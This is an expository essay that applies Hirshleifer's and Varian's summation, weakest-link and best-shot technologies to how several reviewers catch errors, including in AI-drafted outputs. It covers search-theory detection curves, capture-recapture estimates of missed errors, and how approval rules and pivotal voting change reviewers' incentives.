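# Best-shot, weakest-link and summation technologies in multi-reviewer error detection

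## Error detection as a public good

When several people check the same work, all of them benefit if the group catches an error, but each spends their own time looking. Economists study this combination of shared benefit and individual effort as a public goods problem. Three basic rules describe how contributors' separate efforts can combine into a single result. Under *summation*, the result depends on the total of all efforts; under *weakest-link*, only on the smallest single effort; and under *best-shot*, only on the largest.

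Suppose an organisation asks three people to check a report before publication, and the report contains a wrong figure. If they find it in time, the organisation corrects it and all three avoid the embarrassment of having approved it. But a reviewer who spends an afternoon checking the original data gives up their own time. How much checking the report gets depends on what each reviewer expects the other two to do, and on whether their joint work follows the best-shot, weakest-link or summation rule.

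### Shared benefit, private effort

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can be excluded from using it. A caught error fits this description well because the correction helps the reviewer who skimmed the tables as much as the one who found the mistake in them.

When reviewers share the benefit of catching an error, each tends to check less than is best for the group, which is called *free-riding*. Suppose that catching the error is worth ten hours of time to each of three reviewers, and that one more hour of reading by one of them would raise the chance of catching it by 5 percentage points. That hour would bring her a benefit worth half an hour on average, so if she considers only her own interest, she stops reading. But the three reviewers together would have gained an hour and a half's worth. This can happen without laziness or bad faith, because even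 a reviewer who cares a good deal about the report may count only her own third of the benefit.

Whether she gains by reading on also depends on how much the other two read, and the same is true for each of them. Game theorists analyze such situations using the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. If the reviewers read for three, three and five hours, and none would gain by reading more or less while the other two stay as they are, those hours form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the group. There may also be several, some better for everybody than others, and then self-interest alone does not determine which one the group reaches.

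### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, which is a fair description of many goods. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a short article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, gives the example of reducing greenhouse gases. Every country's cuts count toward one total, and no country's cuts are enough if the others keep polluting.

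In a 1983 article in *Public Choice*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that addition is only one of many ways to combine separate contributions into one shared level, and that others matter in practice. He called the rule for combining them a social composition function. The more common name today is *aggregation technology*, a phrase that Sandler (2006) used to explain Hirshleifer's term in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*. Economists use "technology" to mean any relation between inputs and outputs.

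Hirshleifer's best-known example is a low-lying island named Anarchia, where each citizen decides privately how high a dyke to build along his own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island if it gets over any stretch, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dyke. Raising one dyke adds no protection while another stands lower. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects several later examples: a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, a village view that one eyesore spoils, and a chain bridge for which each member of the community supplies a link. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt's *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (2013) mentions a journal's special issue, for which all the contributors wait for the slowest.

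Hirshleifer illustrated the opposite case with missile batteries around a city, all firing at a single incoming nuclear missile. One hit saves everybody and a second adds nothing, so the outcome depends only on whether the best shot is good enough. Econ Focus points out that asteroid defence has the same structure, because one successful interception protects the whole planet.

Hirshleifer also argued that the weakest-link rule tends to arise where every individual has a kind of veto over the total, as when any islander can expose the whole island to flooding by neglecting his dyke. The best-shot rule tends to arise where the community needs a single, overwhelmingly important prize and any individual's effort might secure it.

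His main claim concerned underprovision, the gap between what people contribute voluntarily and what would be best for all of them. He argued that, compared with summation, weakest-link makes this gap considerably smaller and best-shot makes it larger. On the island, a citizen who saves money on his own dyke lowers everyone's protection, including his own, so he has a reason to match what the others build. A missile crew that expects another crew to score the hit, however, can skip the effort, and if every crew reasons this way, the city is left undefended. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later tested this ranking in the laboratory in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods*, predicting the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot.

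Hirshleifer thought the argument could explain the extraordinary amount of unselfish behaviour that historians had noticed in communities struck by disaster. When survival may depend on each person doing his duty, the community is close to the weakest-link case, and even a selfish person has reason to do his part. This is an interpretation of past events, and there are other possible explanations (people may simply feel more for their neighbours in a flood), so it is only modest evidence for the theory.

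The claim needs two qualifications before it is applied to reviewers. First, an islander who cannot gain by free-riding may still build a low dyke if he doesn't trust his neighbours, because a high dyke is wasted money if one of them builds low. Cartwright and colleagues report that the optimistic prediction did well in experiments with two players and much worse in groups of more than three. Second, in best-shot cases, there can be a good chance that somebody acts even when free-riding is severe. Econ Focus notes that a wealthy country with a great deal to lose from an asteroid may pay for the defence by itself, whatever the others do.

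Brooks has a more basic objection to the island example. Suppose two people share a square island, one owning the western half and the other the eastern, so that each has a coastline two side-lengths long. Contrary to the standard account, the western owner can protect himself without relying on his neighbour, by extending his dyke across the middle of the island. He then has to build three side-lengths instead of two, but he stays dry whatever happens in the east. The eastern owner can use the inner dyke as well and needs to build only along his own coast, so together they build five side-lengths where a joint project would have needed four. Acting separately wastes some labour, but the lowest dyke no longer determines how well the whole island is protected.

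I think this objection matters more for reviewing than for dykes.

If an organisation splits a long report equally among three reviewers, errors get through in the part read by the least careful one. The review is a weakest-link task, in which the smallest effort determines the result, only if reviewers cannot or will not cover for each other. A reviewer who doubts a colleague can spend extra time reading the colleague's part too, and the smallest effort then no longer determines the result.

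### Substitutes, complements and the cases in between

The three technologies also differ in how one person's effort affects the value of another's. Two efforts are *substitutes* when more of one lowers the return to the other, and *complements* when it raises that return. Under weakest-link, efforts are complements, as with dykes, where raising one's own stretch is pointless while the neighbour's is lower but becomes worthwhile once he has raised his. Under best-shot, efforts are extreme substitutes, because a contributor who is well behind the best adds nothing by working another hour. Under summation, an hour adds one hour to the total whatever the others have done, but efforts are still substitutes if returns diminish, that is, if the tenth hour of checking raises the chance of a catch by less than the first.

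Real tasks need not sit at any of the three points. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a family of rules between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add them up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the smallest contribution and X is the shared level. This is summation if all weights equal one, and weakest-link if the first weight is one and the rest are zero. Weights that fall gradually describe a task where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. With efforts of 1, 2 and 6 hours and weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the shared level is 3.5, compared with 9 under summation and 1 under weakest-link.

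A second family, which Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse, covers the whole range with one adjustable number, ρ:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The g's are contributions, the β's are fixed positive weights and G is the shared level. At ρ = 1, G is the weighted sum of the contributions. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ goes to −∞ and the largest as ρ goes to ∞. With weights of one third each, the same 1, 2 and 6 hours give 1.8 at ρ = −1, 3 at ρ = 1 (the average, or the sum divided by three) and about 3.7 at ρ = 2. Economists call goods with ρ below 1 "weaker-link" and goods with ρ above 1 "better-shot". Cornes and Hartley show that for weaker-link goods, a higher shared level can make a person's own contribution more productive, and that when this effect is strong enough, people give more when others do.

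### Varian's model of reliability

About two decades after Hirshleifer, the economist Hal Varian applied the three rules to computer systems. Reliability is a public good because everyone who relies on a system benefits from the separate efforts of the programmers and administrators who keep it running. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with city walls. If the defence depends on the strength of one wall that all the builders work on together, their efforts add up, which is summation, or "total effort" in Varian's terms. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the defence is weakest-link. If there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, the defence is best-shot.

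Much of the earlier work, for example on military alliances, examined how a country's income affects its share of the burden. Varian left out income and kept costs, benefits and the probability of failure. This suits reviewing, where the decision to spend another hour usually depends on whether it is worthwhile rather than on the reviewer's income.

In his notation xᵢ is the effort of person i, cᵢ the cost of each unit of that effort, and vᵢ what success is worth to that person. A function F combines the efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. With two people, person i can expect a payoff of

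P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

and the two together can expect

P(F(x₁, x₂))(v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂.

The two lines show the free-rider problem, since the first includes only one person's value and the second includes both. Varian assumes that P increases with F, with diminishing returns, at least over the range that matters.

For reviewers, success means catching an error that is present, so P is one minus the group's *miss probability*, the chance that the error gets past all the checking. The value of a caught error to reviewer i is vᵢ, and vᵢ/cᵢ is that reviewer's *benefit-cost ratio*. Adding a third reviewer to the two-reviewer model only makes the sums longer.

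Suppose, for illustration, that P(F) = F/(F + 2), with effort measured in hours, and that the three reviewers read for 1, 2 and 6 hours.

| Technology | F | Value of F | Chance of a catch | Effect of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 9 | 82% | 83%, whoever reads on |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | 33% | 50%, if the first reviewer reads on |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 6 | 75% | 78%, if the third reviewer reads on |

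The rows describe different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the technologies. The useful comparison is in the last column. Under weakest-link, extra effort by the second and third reviewers has no effect, and under best-shot, extra effort by the first and second has none unless one of them overtakes the third.

A reviewer's *stand-alone effort* is the effort she would choose if nobody else were checking. It is the same under all three technologies, because the sum, minimum and maximum of a single number are all that number. She reads until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost, so vP′(x) = c, where P′ is the gain in probability per unit of extra effort. In the invented formula, a benefit-cost ratio of 50 gives a stand-alone effort of 8 hours, and a ratio of 18 gives 4 hours.

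### From walls to reviewers

Hirshleifer wrote about citizens and Varian about people who build and run computer systems. Neither wrote about reviewers of documents or AI outputs, so applying their technologies to review needs a separate argument.

When all the reviewers answer for the finished work, they all benefit from a caught error. The benefit is shared less if the organisation pays a bounty to whoever finds the mistake, or blames only the person who missed it. Reviewers may also have ways to protect themselves that do nothing for the group. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008), a study of network security, adds such an option to Varian's three cases. Each user in the model can spend on protection, such as a firewall, which helps determine the safety of the whole network, or on insurance, such as a backup, which reduces only that user's own loss. A memo listing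 a reviewer's doubts, filed in case something goes wrong later, is roughly this kind of insurance, because it may save her reputation even if nobody reads it in time to correct the report.

The harder part is specifying F. On the island, the lowest dyke counts because of geography, but no similar physical fact determines how three readings of one report combine. Two reviewers who each spend three hours may find the same errors or quite different ones, and a catch by one of them may or may not be enough to stop publication. Even the missile batteries fit the best-shot rule imperfectly. If each of two batteries hits half the time, and their misses are unrelated, together they stop three missiles in four, which is more than either could stop alone.

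## How separate checks combine into one chance of detection

Two reviewers' chances of catching an error in a report combine much as the two missile batteries' chances do. But to calculate the joint chance, we also need to know how a reviewer's chance of missing an error falls as she reads for longer, and whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### How detection grows with effort

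The usual model of how detection depends on time comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman founded with his work for the US Navy in the 1940s. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains his derivation to sea rescue planners. A stationary object is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. An observer moves through the area along a random path of length L and sees the object if it lies within a strip of width W around the path.

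The path can be divided into n short pieces, each sweeping an area of WL/n. Each piece has a chance of WL/(nA) of passing over the object and 1 − WL/(nA) of missing it. The observer fails only if every piece misses, so the chance of failure is (1 − WL/(nA))^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−WL/A), where exp(−z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −z.

The ratio WL/A is the *coverage* of the search. At a coverage of 1, the observer has swept a total area equal to A, but her random path crosses some spots more than once and misses others, so she finds the object only 63% of the time. At a coverage of 2, she finds it 86% of the time.

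Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the same law to a person checking a draft written by an AI system. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, then V minutes of checking find it with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ). Writing x for V/κ gives the *exponential detection law*:

p = 1 − exp(−x)

Here x is effort in units of the mean time to find an error, and the miss probability is exp(−x). If errors take 20 minutes to find on average, a reviewer who reads for an hour puts in 3 units of effort and catches 95% of them. Each further unit catches 63% of the errors the reviewer has missed so far, so returns diminish.

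Few reviewers read at random. An observer with perfect eyesight who sweeps the area in parallel strips never covers the same spot twice, so her chance of success rises in a straight line with coverage and reaches 100% at a coverage of 1. The U.S. Coast Guard treats this straight line as the upper bound for an organised search and the exponential curve as the lower bound. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA model of people looking for a target on a screen, uses a similar pair of extremes, with one searcher who has no memory of where she has looked and another who searches exhaustively. In visual inspection, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* supplements earlier random-search models with a systematic one.

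A reviewer who reads in order can still end up close to the exponential curve, because she may not notice an error when her eyes pass over it. In the Coast Guard's calculations for orderly searches with weak sensors, two passes that each have a 50% chance of success find the object 75% of the time, and four passes that each have a 25% chance find it 68% of the time. Both searches have a coverage of 1, at which a perfect sensor would find the object 100% of the time and a random search 63%. So a reviewer who reads a report four times from start to finish, but has only a 25% chance of noticing a given error each time, does little better than a random searcher.

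The law also fits some cases badly. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others, and he extended Koopman's theory to detection curves of any shape. One difficulty is that a reviewer may look straight at a wrong figure without knowing that it is wrong, just as a rescuer may see a speck on the water without realising that it is the raft. If a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise a fifth of the errors, her chance of catching an error levels off at 80%, however long she reads.

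### Independent readings add up

Two reviewers' misses are independent if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than one that the first caught. The chance that both miss an error is then the product of their individual chances of missing it. In the Coast Guard's example, one search of an area has a 60% chance of success and a second has a 70% chance. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

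With the exponential law, multiplying the miss probabilities means adding the efforts, because exp(−x₁) × exp(−x₂) = exp(−(x₁ + x₂)). Joint detection is therefore

1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂)).

Only the reviewers' total effort matters, so this is summation. At x = 1, each reviewer alone catches 63% of errors, and the two together catch 86%, as many as one reviewer would catch by reading twice as long.

In a best-shot technology, the less diligent reviewer adds nothing. Here she catches a good share of what her colleague missed, so this isn't best-shot, even though either reviewer can catch the error without help.

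Independence alone doesn't produce summation, however. Suppose that reviewers tire, so that a reviewer who puts in effort x catches an error with probability 1 − exp(−√x). Two independent reviewers with an effort of 1 each still catch 86% of errors, but a single reviewer with an effort of 2 catches only 76%. The organisation then catches more errors by splitting the same total effort between two reviewers.

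### Overlap and the best-shot case

Whatever the shape of the curve, the chance that at least one of two reviewers catches an error is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂,

where p₁₂ is the chance that both catch it. For two reviewers who catch 63% each, joint detection is 126% minus the share that both catch. If they are independent, both catch 40% of errors, which leaves 86%. If they always catch the same errors, both catch 63%, and the second reviewer is useless. They could also overlap less than independent reviewers do. With the smallest possible overlap, 26%, they would catch everything between them, as two specialists might if each recognised the errors that the other couldn't.

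Catches are *nested* if the more diligent reviewer finds everything that the other finds. This can happen quite easily. Suppose two equally observant people both start a long report at page 1 and read until their time runs out. The one who reaches page 60 has seen everything that the other saw before stopping at page 40. Two reviewers who work down the same checklist in the same order are in a similar position. Joint detection is then

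1 − exp(−max(x₁, x₂)),

which is best-shot. Two nested reviewers at x = 1 catch 63%, the same as one.

A large overlap doesn't by itself prove that a task is best-shot, because reviewers also catch the same errors when some errors are easier than others. Suppose that half the errors in a report are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer at x = 1 catches 95% of the easy ones and 31% of the hard ones, for an average of 63%, as before. If a second reviewer has the same rates and catches errors of each kind independently of the first, together they catch nearly 100% of the easy errors but only 52% of the hard ones. That is 76% overall, instead of the 86% the multiplication rule predicts. Yet if each kind of error follows its own exponential law, one reviewer reading for twice as long would also reach 76%. An hour from the second reviewer therefore adds exactly as much as another hour from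 the first, so this is still summation. In the page-by-page case, by contrast, the second reviewer adds nothing until she passes page 60.

In *Simulation-based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections*, Neu, Hanne and colleagues (2002) simulated teams of one to ten code inspectors, using expert knowledge and some industrial data. Each added inspector found fewer new defects than the one before, and beyond seven the gain was slight. The best team size was two to four when they counted the time and effort of the whole project. They attribute the falling gains to overlap, since two or more inspectors are more likely to find the same defect in a larger team. Such overlap would occur even if inspectors had no tendency to think alike. Independent inspectors who each find 40% of defects would find 87% in a team of four and 97% in a team of seven, leaving little for an eighth to find.

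### Dividing the work

So far both reviewers have read the same text. Suppose instead that a report has two parts, that each part contains one error, and that each reviewer reads only one part. The report is clean only if both reviewers succeed. If x₁ and x₂ now measure each reviewer's effort against the mean time to find an error in her own part, and success in one part is unrelated to success in the other, the detection probabilities multiply:

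(1 − exp(−x₁)) × (1 − exp(−x₂))

At x = 1 each reviewer catches her error 63% of the time, and they clean the whole report 40% of the time.

The product resembles weakest-link in that effort helps most where there is least of it, but extra work by the more careful reviewer still helps. If the efforts are 2 and 1, the chance of a clean report is 55%. A third unit from the more careful reviewer raises it to 60%, and a second unit from the other raises it to 75%. Under a strict minimum, the chance would be 63%, the same as for the less careful reading, and more work by the more careful reviewer would not change it. Under the product, the efforts are also complements, because a catch in one part is worth more when a catch in the other is likely.

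The combined chance of detection is a strict minimum only if the error falls where checking is weakest, just as a flood comes in over the lowest dyke. In reviewing, this could happen if a dishonest author knows which part will be read least carefully and hides a false claim there. The chance of catching the claim is then the smaller of the two detection probabilities.

| How the checks combine | Chance of success | Efforts 1 and 1 | Efforts 2 and 1 |
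|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, independent misses (summation) | 1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂)) | 86% | 95% |
| Same text, nested catches (best-shot) | 1 − exp(−max(x₁, x₂)) | 63% | 86% |
| Separate parts, both must be clean (product) | (1 − exp(−x₁))(1 − exp(−x₂)) | 40% | 55% |
| Separate parts, error in the lightest-read part (weakest-link) | 1 − exp(−min(x₁, x₂)) | 63% | 63% |

The two reviewers in the 40% row have twice as much text to cover and two errors to catch, so their result is not evidence against dividing work. A fair comparison uses a single report with an error in each half and two reviewers who each spend one unit of effort, measured against the whole report. If both read everything independently, together they catch each error 86% of the time and both errors 75% of the time. If they take half each, the chances are the same, because each has half as much text to search and one unit of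 effort counts as two.

The difference appears when one reviewer does nothing. If the other does two units of work on the whole report, the chance of catching both errors is still 75%. If they have divided the report, she may spend both units on her own half and miss the error in the other. Dividing the work makes the review weakest-link, or nearly so, because one reviewer's effort can no longer replace the other's.

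The combined chance of detection also depends on what counts as success. If two reviewers each check one half and there is only one error, equally likely to be in either half, the chance of catching it is the average of their detection probabilities. A careless reviewer lowers that average but doesn't reduce her colleague's chance of catching an error in the other half.

### Between the three cases

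Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that pure weakest-link and best-shot cases are uncommon among the problems that countries face together, and that milder versions are often more realistic. They define a weaker-link good as one where the smallest contribution has the greatest marginal effect, and a better-shot good as one where the largest contribution does. They give the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines as an example of a better-shot good, since the second-best effort was still useful.

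Their numerical tables show the difference for two countries. In the weaker-link table, each country gets a benefit of 2 when one supplies one unit and the other supplies none. A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if the idle country supplies it, but only to 3 if the active country does. In the better-shot table, the first unit gives a benefit of 4. A second raises it to 6 if the idle country supplies it and to 7 if the active country does.

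Partly overlapping reviewers are a better-shot case. Suppose half of the less diligent reviewer's work repeats her colleague's and the other half is independent of it. Their effective effort is the larger effort plus half the smaller. When each reviewer's effort is x = 1, their effective effort is 1.5 and they catch 78% of errors, compared with 63% for nested reviewers and 86% for independent ones. An extra hour from the more diligent reviewer counts in full, while one from the other counts for half until she catches up.

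Tiredness works in the other direction. In the family of rules that Cornes and Hartley analyse, ρ sets how easily one person's contribution can replace another's. Economists call it a constant-elasticity family because this ease of replacement stays the same at every level of contribution. The family follows directly from search theory if the chance of finding an error in the next minute changes as a reviewer reads on. Let each reviewer's detection probability be 1 − exp(−x^ρ). For two independent reviewers, the miss probabilities multiply to

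exp(−(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ)),

so joint detection depends on the efforts only through x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ, as in the constant-elasticity formula with all weights equal to one. If ρ is below 1, reviewers tire and the task is weaker-link, because a fresh reader's hour is worth more than a tired one's. If ρ is above 1, reviewers need time to get into the material, and the task is better-shot. With ρ = 2, one reviewer with an effort of 2 catches 98% of errors, against 86% for two with an effort of 1 each. Lijo uses this kind of curve, with ρ at ½ and at 2, to test his own results, and finds that his simple rule for how long to check no longer holds.

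Another important boundary is ρ = 0, where the rule becomes a weighted product of the contributions. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the group can achieve a result above zero without any one member, though it does better when everyone contributes. When ρ is zero or below, the result is zero if any member contributes nothing. The same is true of divided work with an error in every part, except that the detection probabilities multiply rather than the efforts.

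How fast returns diminish also affects how much people contribute. In Arce and Sandler's weaker-link example, where each unit costs its contributor 2, there are seven equilibria, including all those in which both countries contribute the same amount. When returns diminish faster, only two equilibria remain, and in both, one country contributes a single unit and the other contributes nothing. A task with weaker-link technology can therefore produce the free-riding that people associate with best-shot tasks.

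### Estimating overlap from shared catches

Reviewers rarely know in advance how much their findings will overlap, but they can compare their lists afterwards. Suppose two people read a long report separately, each finds 30 genuine errors, and 6 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 54 different errors.

The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or one in five. If the first reviewer's list is a fair sample of all the errors, the second reviewer must have found about one in five of them as well. She found 30, so there should be about 150 in all:

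30 × 30 / 6 = 150

That leaves about 96 errors that nobody found. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and biologists use it to estimate fish populations by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 5 shared errors the estimated total would be 180, and with 7 it would be 129.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers catch errors independently. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) assumes only that an error found by one reviewer is at least as likely as any other to be found by the second, and shows that the estimate of missed errors is then a lower bound. The true number can be much higher, as in the report with easy and hard errors. If that report contains 100 errors, each reviewer finds about 63 and about 50 are found by both, so the formula gives a total of 79. The reviewers have found 76 between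 them and would conclude that about three remain, when there are 24.

Specialists cause the opposite mistake. If one reviewer checks mainly the arithmetic and the other mainly the references, their lists will overlap little even if together they have found nearly every error, and the formula will give far too high a total. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound within each specialism, where the assumption is more likely to hold.

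Shared catches also can't reveal errors that none of the reviewers is able to see. If the report also contains 40 errors that follow from a false belief both reviewers hold, their lists will be the same as they would be without those errors. Overlap can therefore show that a review has missed a lot, but it can't rule that out.

Chang and Zhang give the example of a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The task is to find good papers instead of errors, but the arithmetic is the same. Each reviewer was the only one to pick 30 of the 120, each pair picked 6 that the third reviewer passed over, and all three picked 12. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first picked 30 alone, the second picked 30 alone, and both picked 6, so all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 /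 6 = 150 acceptable papers. The three reviewers therefore found at most 44% of the good papers, and possibly as few as 13%.

A fourth reviewer of the same kind could add at most 30. To learn how many good papers are still missing without assuming anything about the reviewers, the conference has to audit the rejected pile. If experts judged a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers, the conference could estimate the number to within 50, with 95% confidence. An organisation can estimate missed errors the same way by giving a random sample of approved passages to a more thorough checker, although the audit can count only the errors that this checker recognises.

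### An example with three reviewers

One example will be useful for comparing how much reviewers choose to do. Three equally skilled reviewers check the same report. A catch is worth 10 to each of them, and each unit of effort costs the person who makes it 1. The unit is again the mean time to find an error, and any reviewer who finds one can get it corrected, though other approval rules are possible. If P is the group's chance of a catch, reviewer i can expect a payoff of

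10P − xᵢ.

The value of 10 allows for the possibility that there is nothing to find. Such a number might arise from the figures in Lijo's illustration, where an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and catching it saves a net 590 minutes later. If 8.5% of drafts contain an error, a check that is certain to succeed has an expected value of about 50 minutes, which is ten times the 5 minutes that one unit of effort takes.

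Under the exponential law, extra effort by a reviewer working alone raises her chance of a catch at a rate of exp(−x), so she stops when 10 exp(−x) = 1. Her stand-alone effort is therefore the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 units, which is about eleven and a half minutes with Lijo's 5-minute unit. At that effort, she catches the error 90% of the time. Because effort depends on the logarithm of the stakes, making a catch ten times as valuable adds only another 2.3 units.

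The group's chance of a catch depends on the technology as well as on how many of the three put in this effort:

| Technology | P | All three make an effort of 2.3 | Only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)) | 99.9% | 90% |
| Best-shot | 1 − exp(−max(x₁, x₂, x₃)) | 90% | 90% |
| Weakest-link | 1 − exp(−min(x₁, x₂, x₃)) | 90% | 0% |

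## How the approval rule changes the technology

In the example with three reviewers, anyone who found the error could get it corrected. Many organisations give a single reviewer less power. A journal editor may go ahead if two of three referees are satisfied, and a software team may accept a change as soon as one colleague approves it. The *approval rule* turns the reviewers' verdicts into a decision to release or stop the work, and changing the rule can change the technology even if everyone reads the same way.

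### One flag or one approval

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares ways of deciding on investment projects when every evaluator sometimes rejects a good project or approves a bad one. In a *hierarchy*, a project passes upward and the organisation accepts it only if every level approves. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project rejected by one unit can still go to another, as an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. In a *committee* of n members, everyone evaluates every project, and a project goes ahead if at least k members approve.

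A hierarchy of reviewers stops the work whenever one of them flags an error. Under the exponential law with independent misses, this is summation. A polyarchy stops a bad output only if every reviewer flags it, and the chance of that is

(1 − exp(−x₁)) × (1 − exp(−x₂)) × (1 − exp(−x₃)).

The same kind of product applied to a report divided into parts, although here all three reviewers read the same text. If one reviewer approves without reading, the product falls to zero, however careful the other two are. Stopping errors has become a weakest-link task, or nearly one. The same would happen if any one of several people could authorise an AI agent's action. This fits Hirshleifer's remark that weakest-link tends to arise where everybody has a kind of veto, since each reviewer can now veto the decision to stop.

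The match between approval rule and technology is exact when catches are nested, meaning that a reviewer who reads longer catches every error that the others catch. If three reviewers read for 1, 2 and 6 hours, detection depends on the 6 hours when one flag stops the work, on the 2 hours when two must flag the error, and on the 1 hour when all three must.

If the three reviewers in the running example each catch 90% of errors and miss them independently, the group's chance of stopping a bad output is:

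| Approval rule | All three make an effort of 2.3 | One of them approves without reading |
|---|---|---|
| One flag stops the work | 99.9% | 99% |
| Two flags stop the work | 97.2% | 81% |
| Only three flags stop the work | 72.9% | 0% |

Majority voting protects the group against one idle reviewer only in part, because the other two must then both catch the error.

### False alarms

These figures strongly favor letting any one reviewer stop the work, but they leave out the good work that reviewers stop by mistake. Suppose that three independent reviewers each flag 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. The probability that at least two of them flag a bad output is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78.4%. For a good output, it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad.

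| Approval rule | Bad outputs stopped | Good outputs stopped | Bad outputs released, of 100 | Good outputs stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag stops the work | 97.3% | 27.1% | 3 | 244 |
| Two flags stop the work | 78.4% | 2.8% | 22 | 25 |
| Only three flags stop the work | 34.3% | 0.1% | 66 | 1 |

The technology for passing good work is the reverse of the technology for catching errors. When one flag stops the work, any reviewer can catch an error for the whole group, but good work gets through only if all three approve it, so one reviewer who flags everything can block every output. When one approval releases the work, good outputs almost always get through, but one careless reviewer is enough to let an error through.

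The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common bad outputs are. In the table, moving from a majority rule to a single-flag rule stops 19 more bad outputs and 219 more good ones. The change is worthwhile only if releasing a bad output does at least 11.6 times as much harm as stopping a good one. If only 1% of outputs were bad, the ratio would have to be at least 127. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best rule requires more approvals when the set of projects is worse.

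More reviewers can reduce the trade-off if the organisation also changes the approval rule. With five reviewers and two flags needed to stop the work, the group stops 96.9% of bad outputs and only 8.1% of good ones. That is nearly as many bad outputs as three reviewers stop when one flag is enough. Sah and Stiglitz point out that both kinds of mistake disappear in a very large committee if the required share of approvals lies between the rates at which members approve bad and good projects, which here are 30% and 90%. Organisations don't use committees that large because each evaluation takes resources.

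The number of readings also depends on whether reviewers work at the same time or in turn. A committee of three reads every output three times. In a hierarchy, later reviewers see only what the earlier ones approved, and in a polyarchy, only what they rejected. With the rates in the table and 10% of outputs bad, a hierarchy needs about 2.6 readings per output and a polyarchy about 1.2. The polyarchy needs fewer because the first reviewer releases most outputs without further review.

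### When a verdict changes the decision

Sah and Stiglitz mostly treat each evaluator's error rates as fixed, though they acknowledge that the rates may depend on how the organisation makes decisions. This dependence matters a great deal when reviewers choose how hard to look, because a reviewer's effort affects the outcome only when her verdict is *pivotal*, meaning that changing it would change the decision.

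Suppose again that the other two reviewers each flag 70% of bad outputs. If one flag stops the work, the third reviewer's flag changes the outcome only when both of the others miss the error, which happens 9% of the time. Under majority rule, her flag changes the outcome when exactly one of the others flags the output (42%). If all three must flag it, hers changes the outcome when both of the others flag it (49%). So if she raises her own detection rate by 10 percentage points, the group's rate rises by 0.9, 4.2 or 4.9 points, respectively.

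If the other two reviewers improve until each catches 90% of errors, the chance that the third reviewer's flag is decisive becomes 1% when one flag is enough, 18% under majority rule and 81% when all three must flag the error. Efforts are therefore substitutes when one flag is enough and complements when every reviewer must flag the error. Under majority rule, they are complements while the others catch fewer than half of the errors and substitutes once they catch more. So careless reviewers under majority rule can stay careless, because each has little reason to look for errors that probably no one else would flag.

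A reviewer can also infer something about the work from being pivotal, and this may change how she votes. Suppose one flag stops the work, 10% of outputs are bad, and she has doubts about the one in front of her. Her flag makes a difference only if her two colleagues approve the output. Among the outputs that she alone would flag, only 8% are bad. Unless releasing a bad output is at least 11.6 times as harmful as stopping a good one, she does better to approve it despite her doubts. The single-flag rule became worthwhile at this same ratio, and a result by Austen-Smith and Banks explains why the two match. *Information Acquisition and Decision Making in Committees* (Gerling, Grüner and colleagues, 2003), a survey for the European Central Bank, describes their result that voting by one's own evidence is rational for everyone only if the voting rule is already the best way to combine that evidence.

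Feddersen and Pesendorfer, also covered in the survey, apply this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can change the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, and that many votes may outweigh her doubts. As a result, the chance of convicting an innocent person doesn't approach zero as the jury grows, though it does under rules that require less than unanimity. A review in which one flag stops the work has the same structure, because release requires every reviewer's approval.

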